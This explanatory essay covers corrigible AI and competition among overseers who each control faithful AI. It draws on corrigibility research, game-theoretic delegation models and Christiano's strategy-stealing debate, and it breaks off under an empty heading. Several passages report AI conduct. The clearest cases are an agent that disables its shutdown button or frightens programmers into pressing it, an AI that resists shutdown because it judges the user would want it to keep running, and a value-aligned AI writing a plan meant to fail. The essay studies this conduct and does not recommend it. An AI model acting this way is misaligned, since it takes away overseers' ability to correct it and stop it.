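# Competition among overseers equipped with corrigible AI and the loss of time to reflect

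## Corrigible AI and a world of many overseers

A corrigible AI keeps its overseer, or principal, informed and in control, and accepts correction, including shutdown. The overseer is the person or institution whose intentions the AI serves. Many AI safety researchers regard building such systems as the central problem of their field. A smaller group has asked what might still go wrong once that problem is solved. Several governments or companies could each have a powerful AI that does what they intend, and competition could still push them into irreversible decisions before any of them has had time to work out its own goals.

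### Corrigibility, intent alignment and value alignment

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the idea its first formal treatment. The paper starts from the problem that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because it will stop pursuing the goal after the change. Under the paper's definition, a corrigible system does at least four things. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

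This is harder to engineer than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 2 for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. If it behaves normally, it can expect a score of 6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 point, it can expect 9, so it disables the button. Now raise the score for shutting down to 20. The agent can expect 15 if it behaves normally, but 20 if it frightens the programmers into pressing the button. If both outcomes are worth 10, the agent gains nothing by disabling the button or by getting it pressed. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures and said they knew of no design that met all their requirements. A decade later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposed ranking an agent's aims strictly, so that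 deference to humans, access to the off switch and truthfulness all outrank the task.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly. In an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) wanted AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right system, avoid unpleasant surprises, keep effective control of his resources, and "make better decisions and clarify my preferences". The last item is important here because it means that a corrigible AI in this sense helps its principal think, provided the principal has time to do so.

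Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI intent-aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed that the person wanted apples. Christiano set aside the problem of "figuring out which thing is right". Intent alignment and corrigibility usually occur together, since most people want a machine that stops when they tell it to. A value-aligned AI, by contrast, pursues good outcomes directly, whatever its operator orders.

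A corrigible system and a value-aligned one can respond differently to the same request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model instead dwells on the need to justify the business ethically. A corrigible system would also write the plan, point out what might go wrong, check with the user before signing a lease, and abandon the project if asked. A value-aligned system would first consider the people the cigarettes will kill. It might refuse, argue for some other business, or even write a plan that it expected to fail, depending on which it judged would do the most good. It would have reason to accept shutdown only if it thought shutdown would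 lead to better results.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. Deferring only to legitimate principals rules out obeying thieves and impostors, but not obeying a legitimate government that gives a rash order.

### Why developers may choose obedience

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) expects developers to design their first really capable systems to follow instructions. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He argues that to build a value-aligned AGI, developers would have to settle what is good and specify it precisely enough to hold far into the future. An instruction-following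 system only has to understand what people mean by what they say, which language models already do most of the time. Its developers can ask it how it would interpret a command, tell it to check before doing anything consequential, and shut it down and rebuild it when they dislike the answers.

Herd models corrigible AI on a good employee. An employee told to set up a European division would bring the boss several plans rather than spend the whole budget on one without asking. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check". The scheme needs time, and he expects months or years between near-human and superhuman AI. He concedes that a much faster jump could make it fail.

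Another, plainer motive is that people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the aggregate of everyone's, as Herd observes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024).

A year later, Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, was more confident that developers would try instruction-following but less confident that it was easy. An AI whose strongest aim is to carry out the last instruction has a reason to block the next one, including an order to stop. If its strongest aim is instead to be ready for the next instruction, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would receive no instructions after being shut down. Herd suggests a ranked list with shutdown at the top, but admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.

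OpenAI's stated policy fits his forecast well. The company writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its own rules and instructions from developers and users. Otherwise OpenAI would find itself "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But the policy combines this deference with some hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, that bind the model whatever a user or developer requests. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, complained in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025) that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. Wiblin adds in his introduction that no AI company is working on it.

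Companies are not building purely obedient AI, but the worry about rival overseers applies to any AI that will carry out its principal's competitive orders. A rule against bomb-making doesn't forbid most of those orders.

A world with several overseers is easy to imagine. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind.

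### Payoffs, equilibria and improvements

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Three of its terms recur in the debate. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, by that player's own standards. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

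Suppose two principals, A and B, can each either wait and think or act at once. The payoffs are again invented, and A's is listed first in each cell.

| | B waits | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A acts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by acting and 3 by waiting. If B acts, A gets 1 by acting and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by acting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In the only Nash equilibrium of this Prisoner's Dilemma, both act and each gets 1. If both waited, each would get 3, a Pareto improvement, but neither can bring that about alone.

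The outcome depends heavily on the reward for acting alone. If that reward is cut from 4 to 2, a principal who expects the other to wait does best by waiting too. Both waiting is then also an equilibrium, and the problem becomes whether the principals trust each other to wait. The table also assumes that A and B know what they want, which may not be true of rival overseers.

### The worry as an argument

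The argument has five premises.

1. Several principals have powerful AI that does as they intend.
2. Their aims partly conflict.
3. Each gains by acting before the others.
4. Some of these acts are irreversible: neither the people who took them nor anyone else can later undo the effects.
5. Choosing well among them takes more thought than the race allows.

The conclusion is that overseers make irreversible choices before they have reflected, even though no AI disobeys anyone. Reflection, or deliberation, means working out, alone or with others, what one wants and should do.

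The argument applies when the principals' aims conflict only partly, so that everyone could do better by slowing down but each is still tempted not to. If their aims coincided, it would hardly matter who moved first. If their aims conflicted completely, any gain to one would be a loss to another, and there would be no Pareto improvement for the race to destroy.

Aims can also conflict within a single system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that one agent commonly answers to a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and an end user, whose interests may differ. A developer can settle these conflicts by ranking the parties, as OpenAI does, but no such ranking covers the models of competing companies or of different states.

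Corrigibility offers limited protection against irreversible acts. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), developers may need to change an AI's goal because they specified it wrongly, because the AI generalised badly from its training, or because they changed their minds, perhaps after AI had helped moral philosophers make progress. A corrigible AI allows all of these changes, but changing its goal does not undo what it has already done on its principal's orders, such as wrecking a rival's industry or starting a war.

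*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a billionaire who wants to leave a fortune to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks a helper for guidance. Almost anything the helper emphasises will shape what the billionaire ends up valuing. Armstrong concluded that a strongly corrigible AI would first have to work out what human values are. Christiano replied in the comments that one can judge the helper by what it is trying to achieve. On either view, the billionaire has not yet formed the intention that a faithful helper is supposed to serve, and forming it takes time. Governments deciding what to do with much larger powers are unlikely to have clearer intentions.

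The argument also assumes, though none of the five premises says so, that the principals cannot bind themselves to wait. Corrigibility may make binding themselves harder. One commenter on Christiano's 2017 essay pointed out that if people can override any commitment their AI makes, no AI can trust another more than it trusts that AI's user. Another replied that making binding agreements and delegating to an AI are separate problems, and that a person already bound by some other means could safely delegate to a corrigible AI. If that reply is right, the principals could escape the race by finding another way to bind themselves.

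This danger differs from two better-known ones. The first is an AI that works against the people it is supposed to serve. Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), gave the stock example of a system that wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Better alignment would fix that, but it would not change any number in the table above, where both AIs already do exactly as they are told. The second is a lone principal who blunders. Someone with an obedient AI and no rival can still do something terrible and permanent out of haste or stupidity, but no outside pressure forces them to hurry. They can wait without the disadvantage that waiting brings when there is a rival, and a good corrigible AI would recommend doing so.

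That difference was already at issue in 2018, when Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, argued in the comments under Armstrong's post. One of Wei Dai's fears was that an honest AI with an uneven grasp of moral philosophy could talk its user into false values. Christiano answered that an aligned AI could be as cautious about irreversible commitments as its user would be, but granted that in a situation "that requires making a hasty moral judgment" nobody could avoid the risk of error. A race among overseers is such a situation. Wei Dai doubted that caution about values would work out well if everything else was moving very fast. Christiano also named, as one of the most serious problems outside alignment, that AI would give people destructive technologies without improving their ability to coordinate. In 2019 he considered the related question of whether people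 with aligned AI could keep their influence over the future while they deliberated about how to use it.

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argued that AGI which always tries to do what its operators want would itself create catastrophic risks. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* holds that solving intent alignment before anyone has aligned AI with society's values could increase the danger. Herd thought intent alignment could probably be solved, but by August 2024 he was describing the aftermath as a Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins. He thought a handful of governments, each with its own superhuman AI, might survive such a standoff for a while, but he did not think they could do so indefinitely unless the AIs came up with ways of coordinating that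 no human had yet thought of.

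## How faithful agents can leave everyone they serve worse off

Herd's comparison of rival governments to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma was informal. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalized a similar worry mathematically. They proved that AI systems can serve their principals perfectly and still leave them with almost none of what they could have had.

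### One set of moves, two sets of payoffs

In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one AI agent. Every combination of the agents' moves leads to an outcome with two sets of payoffs. The payoffs in the agent game measure how well the outcome meets the agents' objectives, and those in the principal game measure how good it is for the principals.

A delegation game can go wrong through a failure of control, when an agent does not act as its principal would wish, or through a failure of cooperation, when the agents together produce a poor outcome. Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into problems of alignment and problems of capabilities.

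| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Does the agent want what its principal wants? | Is the agent good at getting what it wants? |
| **Cooperation** | Do the agents want similar things? | Can the agents work together when they want different things? |

These four properties are independent. Whatever values any three of them have, the fourth can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the game. Researchers could therefore solve everything in the top row without learning anything about the bottom row.

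To measure individual alignment, they first have to deal with the fact that payoff scales are arbitrary. Doubling all of someone's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, changes none of their choices. So they centre each list of payoffs by subtracting a constant, and then divide it by its size. They measure size with a norm, written *m*, which is a rule for assigning a length to a list of numbers. If û is the principal's rescaled list and u is the agent's, individual alignment is

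IA = 1 − ½ *m*(û − u)

Each rescaled list has length 1, so two lists can be at most 2 apart. Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for exactly opposite ones.

Individual capability takes the other agents' behaviour as given and asks how much of the available payoff the agent captures:

IC = 1 − ε, where ε = (best − achieved) / (best − worst)

An agent that makes its best possible reply scores 1, and one that makes its worst possible reply scores 0. Control is perfect when every agent scores 1 on both measures.

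### Two cars and two roads

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose each passenger's payoffs are the same as their car's, so that control is perfect.

| | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
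|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Car 1 does better on the autobahn whatever car 2 does. It gets a payoff of 3 rather than 2 if car 2 is there too, and 6 rather than 0 if car 2 is not. The same is true for car 2, so both take the autobahn and the average payoff is 3. If only one had taken it, the average would have been 4.

If the cars split up, the passenger on the beachfront gets 2 instead of 3, so splitting up alone is not a Pareto improvement. If the cars toss a coin for the autobahn, each passenger gets 4 on average, which is a Pareto improvement. But the car that loses the toss would still do better by joining the other on the autobahn, so something has to make it stick to the beachfront.

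In the paper's original version, the passengers' payoffs differ from the cars', and the first passenger prefers the beachfront. When both cars take the autobahn, the passengers get 2 and 3, but they would get 4 and 6 if the first car took the beachfront. The first car's alignment with its passenger is only 1/3, and the second car's is 5/6. Better control could secure the better outcome, because neither passenger would then want to switch roads, but it can't help when the cars' payoffs already match their passengers'.

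### Perfect control with almost everything lost

The cars' loss of one point out of four is not catastrophic, but the paper's Lemma 2 shows that losses can be much worse. For any number x above 0, however small, there is a two-player, two-action game with perfect control and only one Nash equilibrium in which the principals lose a share 1 − x of the range between the worst and the ideal average payoff. The ideal is the average they would get if each could somehow have their favourite outcome at the same time.

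The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma. The following payoffs, with x below 1, meet its conditions. Someone who betrays a cooperating partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 1 − x/2, and if both betray, each gets x/2. Betrayal always yields x/2 more than cooperation, so both betray.

If x is 0.02, each player betrays the other for an extra 0.01, and each ends up with 0.01 when they could have had 0.99. Unlike in the autobahn case, a single alternative outcome would have left both principals better off.

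Lemma 2 is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how common such games are. It also measures the loss as a share of the stakes, which could be trivial. Still, the lemma rules out any general guarantee that perfect control leads to good outcomes.

Lemma 4 shows that a loss this large doesn't require a serious conflict of aims. The proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two travellers lose identical luggage and each names a price. The airline pays both of them the lower price, then adds a small bonus for whoever named it and deducts a small penalty from the other. The travellers' interests are almost identical, since both want high prices. But each gains a little by undercutting the other, and at the only equilibrium both name the lowest price allowed. As the number of possible prices grows, the travellers' collective alignment approaches 1, and so does the share of welfare they lose.

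The argument about rival overseers doesn't require their aims to conflict much. I would not rely too heavily on the Traveller's Dilemma, though, because its result depends on both players following the logic of undercutting to the lowest allowed claim.

Players who stopped early would do far better, even though they would score slightly lower on individual capability.

### What limits the loss

Sourbut and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best attainable. For n principals, it is

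loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂(1 − IA) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

The first term adds up the agents' misalignment, weighting each agent by m̂, the strength of its principal's preferences. K is a constant that depends on the norm. In the square brackets, w⋆ is the best average payoff the agents could reach, w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst they might get if they also make mistakes. CC is their collective capability, roughly the share of the gap between w₀ and w⋆ that they close by working together. The factor r\* converts the agents' payoff scale into the principals', and R covers cases where no single conversion fits everyone.

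Under perfect control, the first term and w₀ − w_ε are both zero. For the cars whose passengers agree with them, r\* is 1 and R is zero, which leaves (1 − CC)(4 − 3). If collective capability (CC) is zero, they can lose up to 1 point, and they do lose that much. If it were 0.5, they would lose at most half a point.

R matters because perfect control and perfect cooperation guarantee only an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else, which may not be the one with the highest average payoff for the principals. Suppose one passenger is rushing to hospital and the other is going for a swim, but both cars score speed on the same scale. Cooperative cars will take different roads, but they may give the autobahn to the swimmer.

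No amount of cooperation can remove all of the shortfall from the ideal. A second bound limits the gap between the ideal average and the best attainable average, and this bound shrinks as the players' aims become more aligned. In the car example, the ideal average is 6 and the best attainable average is 4, because the cars can't both have the autobahn to themselves.

To test the bounds, the researchers varied one of the four measures at a time, held the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step, each with about ten outcomes. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. In a separate test on 100 random games, alignment was far easier to estimate from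 limited observations than capabilities were. These tests checked the mathematics on random payoffs and did not involve any actual AI system.

### Language models that play for their users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies for three games that pit individual interests against the group's. Players could cooperate by contributing to a public good in one game, helping to prevent a disaster in another, and limiting their harvest of a shared resource in the third. The researchers asked for half of the 9,216 strategies to be selfish and half to favour the group, and the models broadly complied. In the public-goods game, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's group-minded strategies cooperated 67% of the time and its selfish ones 9%.

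The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model choice and attitude of users with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations, the groups achieved the following shares of the range between the lowest and highest possible total payoff.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

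In the groups of 64, selfish instructions took over, and only 9% to 19% of users still had group-minded agents. The groups of 4 did much better, but still fell well short of the maximum in two of the three games. The rules of the public-goods game account for some of the difference, because a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The agents were also anonymous and could not communicate, unlike governments or large companies. A contest among a few AI powers would probably look more like the groups of 4.

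### Reflect or rush

Suppose two principals, A and B, each have perfect control of an AI. Each AI can either leave its principal time to reflect or rush into an irreversible choice. The payoffs below are invented, and A's are listed first.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both reflect** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **A rushes, B reflects** | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **A reflects, B rushes** | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
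| **Both rush** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier choice between waiting and acting. A gets a higher payoff from rushing even if B is certain to reflect, so trust does not help and the payoffs have to change. A penalty for rushing would be enough if it were more than 1, or more than 2 if a principal who rushes has only a 50% chance of getting caught. But the penalty is hard to enforce if the rush leaves nobody strong enough to impose it. The principals might also change the payoffs by bargaining or by letting each other inspect their AIs.

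In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, A wants to reflect if B will, as in the earlier case where the reward for acting alone was cut. If A thinks B will reflect with probability q, A can expect 4q from reflecting and 1 + 2q from rushing. A should therefore reflect if q is above one half, even without a penalty for rushing.

A needs less confidence that B will reflect when shared reflection is more valuable. If it were worth 10 to each principal instead of 4, A would need only a one-in-eight chance of B reflecting. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same point about a race to build superintelligence, and conclude that states could cooperate even if they could check on each other only imperfectly. Askell and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write that any change to the payoffs that solves a Prisoner's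 Dilemma will also solve a stag hunt.

A lot therefore depends on which game the overseers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as central to the case for racing, and rejects that model partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman think the superintelligence race is a trust dilemma, because it could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home.

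*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Their choice depends on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the benefit of winning. When the states are almost level and the harm seems small relative to the benefit, racing is the only stable outcome. If the harm is greater, the race can become an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does. If it is greater still, each state pauses whatever the other does.

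This is a problem for anyone who hopes that corrigible AI will calm the race. The catastrophe in that model is loss of control, which corrigibility is supposed to prevent. If corrigibility worked, the prize for winning would be as large as before but racing would be less frightening, so an assurance game could turn back into a race that only enforcement can stop. The risks of war and concentrated power would still give the principals reasons for restraint, as would the fear of making a permanent mistake, if they took it seriously enough.

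### What the delegation model leaves out

In the delegation model, every principal has exactly one agent. In practice, one company's AI system may serve millions of people, and a government may run thousands of agents. The model also leaves out the possibility that two rivals share an agent.

The principals take no actions, so they cannot correct their agents or shut them down. That omits most of what distinguishes corrigible AI from AI that simply shares its principal's preferences, although a multi-agent version of the off-switch game would include shutdown. It also omits any effect of delegation on the principals. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), groups trying to avert a shared loss succeeded significantly more often when people could choose or program an artificial delegate. Other research in the review suggests that delegating can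 make people more selfish and more willing to cheat.

The agents also play only once. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, and Askell and colleagues note that the game may then look more like a stag hunt. Repetition can also create a dilemma where there was none. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race game in which two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get 1 each. Without any risk of ruin, both do better by being unsafe. But the risk builds up over the race, and if its maximum exceeds about 13%, both would do better overall by playing safe.

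However, principals can punish each other only if there is a next round, and an irreversible choice may not leave one. Repeated smaller decisions could help them build trust, but the final decision whether to rush may still be a one-shot game.

In the model, the principals' preferences are also fixed. Suppose the first passenger sets off wanting speed, in a car perfectly aligned with that wish. After an hour's thought, the passenger decides the beachfront would be nicer, which gives the payoffs in the paper's original example. The car's alignment has fallen from 1 to 1/3, although the car has not changed. Overseers who rush may likewise get exactly what they wanted at the time, and only later work out that they wanted something else.

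## Keeping reflection apart from competition

Overseers could avoid such regrets if they did not have to make up their minds before the competition was over. In 2021 Christiano proposed that AIs compete while the people they serve take their time to think. He called this goal decoupling deliberation from competition, and saw intent alignment as one step towards it.

Christiano counted learning about the world and resolving disagreements as part of deliberation. Competition, for him, included making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes participants to become the kind of people who can win a fight, to hand decisions to whatever AI is available first, and to adopt the ideologies that spread best. Christiano expected AI to speed up competition, and feared that this would lead people to a future they did not want.

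### Pausing or decoupling

In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could pause their competition until they had worked out what they wanted and settled their disagreements. A pause would be demanding, because they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage. It would also help some people more than others. A weapons freeze, for instance, is worst for whoever has the best weapons.

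Under decoupling, Alice and Bob would keep competing, but who was winning would not affect what either came to want. People already do a little of this. An entrepreneur may plan to make a fortune first and decide how to give it away later, but twenty years in business will probably have changed them by then. AI could help by taking over the business. Alice would tell her AI to keep her safe and to build up flexible influence, meaning money, power or other resources whose use she can decide later. Once she knew what she wanted, she would tell the AI how to use them. Christiano thought her own efforts would eventually add so little to her AI's that she could leave the competition to it entirely. Pausing is the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

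He imagined that life for Alice and Bob would be fairly ordinary. Although he expected explosive economic growth within 50 to 100 years, he hoped that many people would still live in recognisable ways, raising children, arguing about philosophy and changing slowly enough to cope.

In the reflect-or-rush games, each principal had to choose between reflecting and rushing. Decoupling is an attempt to do both, and whether it can work depends on what an AI must do to stay competitive. Alice can have her AI build a power station now and decide later what to do with the electricity. But if her AI has to destroy Bob's power stations to keep up, she can't wait until she is ready to decide whether to allow it.

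It is also unclear how much time Alice and Bob would have for reflection. Christiano had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but he conceded in the comments under his essay that this might be unrealistic. He guessed, with little confidence, that people would first make some very fast agreements so that slow thinkers did not fall far behind, and would then deliberate over years or decades. If so, some bargaining would have to come before most of the thinking. He also did not expect decoupling to be complete, since Alice can learn from Bob in the same conversation in which he tries to manipulate her.

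### The strategy-stealing assumption

Decoupling doesn't help Alice if postponing her decisions makes her lose. Christiano addressed this problem in 2019 with what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy for gaining a similar amount of flexible influence.

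The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the second player's method. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

Christiano applied the idea to a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. The people can divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1%. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the 100 contestants can expect 1% of the future, so people together can expect 99%. The AI has definite goals and people have not worked out theirs, but this gives it no advantage as long as the resources it needs, such as money and factories, are useful for almost any goal.

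The argument comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's game, all players choose from the same set of actions, and each receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The outcome may also depend on a fact about the environment that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proved that if a coalition knows its opponents' policy and contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact is.

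The proof follows the same steps as the story about the 99 groups. With k = 100, the coalition forms 99 groups of the same size as the opposing side. Each group chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the opponents. By symmetry, all 100 sides have the same expected share, so the opponents' expected share is at most 1/100. Only the members of each small group have to act together, so the coalition doesn't need to be better organised than its opponents.

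Taylor also proved that minorities have no comparable protection. This is a serious limitation for rival overseers, since none of them may hold a majority. Suppose three equally strong governments each name a number from 1 to 100, and those that name the most popular number split a prize. If two of them secretly agree on a random number, the third has a 1% chance of matching it and can expect about 0.3% of the prize. Taylor's theorem can therefore protect a large majority that wants to reflect from a small minority that doesn't, but it doesn't protect one government among three.

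Even for a majority coalition, the share of the total it can guarantee itself rises in steps as the coalition grows. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half of the total.

Taylor's more practical reservation was that the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. A landlocked country can't copy its rival's navy. It would have to copy the rival's way of turning a given position into power, and Taylor thought it far from obvious how to define that. Christiano imagined an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival had used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and mimicking it.

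### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

1. People cannot build aligned AI, so they cannot use AI to gain influence for themselves.
2. Values drift from one generation to the next.
3. Institutions pursue aims of their own, such as short-term targets that nobody really cares about.
4. People are fragile, and a rival can threaten the things that keep them alive.
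5. A rival can change what people want, which may be easier than attacking them.
6. Some values are easier to persuade people of than others.
7. A minority can extract concessions by threatening what the majority values.
8. Reckless actors can take risks that cautious ones cannot.
9. Some groups find it easier than others to unite and coordinate.
10. Simulated civilisations might affect the best strategy in ways that are hard to foresee.
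11. People also care about the near term, and spend resources on it.

He still thought the assumption plausible enough to serve as a default. Some readers thought his list showed the assumption was mostly false. Wei Dai suggested that researchers treat it as a goal and try to make it true, and Christiano agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

When every AI is faithful, only the first item disappears. The contestants are then people and institutions with their own faithful AIs, and the question is whether some of them have aims that are easier to pursue in a race.

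Human fragility is a particular problem for principals who want time to reflect, because an AI waiting for instructions needs someone alive to give them. In Christiano's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Two governments with populations to protect are vulnerable to the same threats, so neither has an obvious advantage over the other, but a small group with a well-stocked bunker and no concern for anyone outside it would have one. Christiano thought that people could, as a last resort, go into cold storage until the danger had passed, though he admitted that most would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary.

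Defending other values requires sacrifices even when nobody's life is in danger. Christiano thought people might accept physical isolation from anything frightening, but that they would lose much more by cutting themselves off from other people to avoid manipulation. A principal who values open discussion therefore has more to defend than one who is content to live in isolation with fixed beliefs.

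Caring about the present can reduce an overseer's share of resources just as much. Suppose A and B start with equal resources that grow by 10% a year if reinvested. A reinvests everything, while B spends half of each year's growth on people alive now. With these invented numbers, A holds 72% of the total after 20 years and 91% after 50. B could limit this loss by initially setting aside half its resources for people alive now and reinvesting all the growth on the rest. B would then keep a third of the invested total indefinitely. Christiano had something like this in mind when he argued that caring less about the long term might lead to a one-time loss of influence without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could be a large mistake if, after reflection, people wished they had put more weight on the long term.

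Threats and recklessness favour whoever has less to lose. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% have no equivalent threat to make. Faithful AI does not help here, and could make matters worse if it reliably carried out such threats. Wei Dai raised the case of people who might want a barren universe, for example to end all suffering, and Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage.

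Christiano was less troubled by institutions with aims of their own, because he thought they were still considerably weaker than the people in them. But he said he would worry more about them if AI alignment were not an issue. That condition is met when rival overseers have faithful AI, and many of those overseers are institutions. A ministry's officials might all privately want more time to reflect and still tell its AI to maximise this year's advantage, because that is how the ministry measures success.

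A commenter illustrated another difficulty with two equally fast gunslingers. One decides to copy the other's strategy, sees that it is to shoot first, and is killed before he can use it. The commenter thought that, with current technology, a hidden group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources might have a good chance of wiping out everyone else. Another commenter answered that strategy-stealing requires only that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone waits and then imitates. That is a fair reply about the logic, but in a duel the equally good strategy is to shoot first. Where a first strike works, the strategy-stealing assumption can be true and the principals may still have no time to reflect.

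### Can an AI that defers to people plan as well as one that does not?

Wei Dai thought that corrigibility would get in the way. People make mistakes about what will serve them in the long run. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will follow them even when they are mistaken, while a rival AI with a fixed goal can plan decades ahead and exploit those mistakes. Users also can't copy a rival's strategy if they don't understand it. Wei Dai compared their situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may see that the opponent is getting better positions but be unable to respond without letting another AI choose every move.

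Christiano replied that this was too narrow a reading of short-term preferences. He meant something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company", which might be a bad idea. An AI instructed to acquire flexible influence can plan as cleverly as any rival. If the user believes that rivals are gathering more useful resources, then the user wants to gather those resources.

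Wei Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier essays had described AIs with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that the systems would be safe, and on broad ones to argue that they could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only components for training a more capable system. He wrote that corrigibility "is about short-term preferences-on-reflection", roughly what users would want in the near term if they could think it through properly. He argued that it could hardly mean anything else, because users of a very capable AI may be unable to tell whether they are really in control, so the AI cannot simply go by their impression.

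Acting on a user's preferences-on-reflection makes the AI more competitive, but the discussion soon raised the problem that such an AI might resist being shut down. If a user pressed the off switch and the AI believed that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it would resist, whereas a system that is corrigible under the definition of Soares and colleagues would shut down. Christiano acknowledged that, to guard against errors, developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where people would not prefer it on reflection.

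He is probably right when the resources are generic, such as money and computing power. A principal who asks for these doesn't need to understand every step, provided other AI systems can help check that the plan does what it should. Wei Dai's objection is stronger when the principal might object to how the resources are acquired. A chess player can safely let an AI pick the moves because the goal of the game is fixed, but delegating is less safe for principals who haven't yet decided what they want.

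### When the principal has no intention yet

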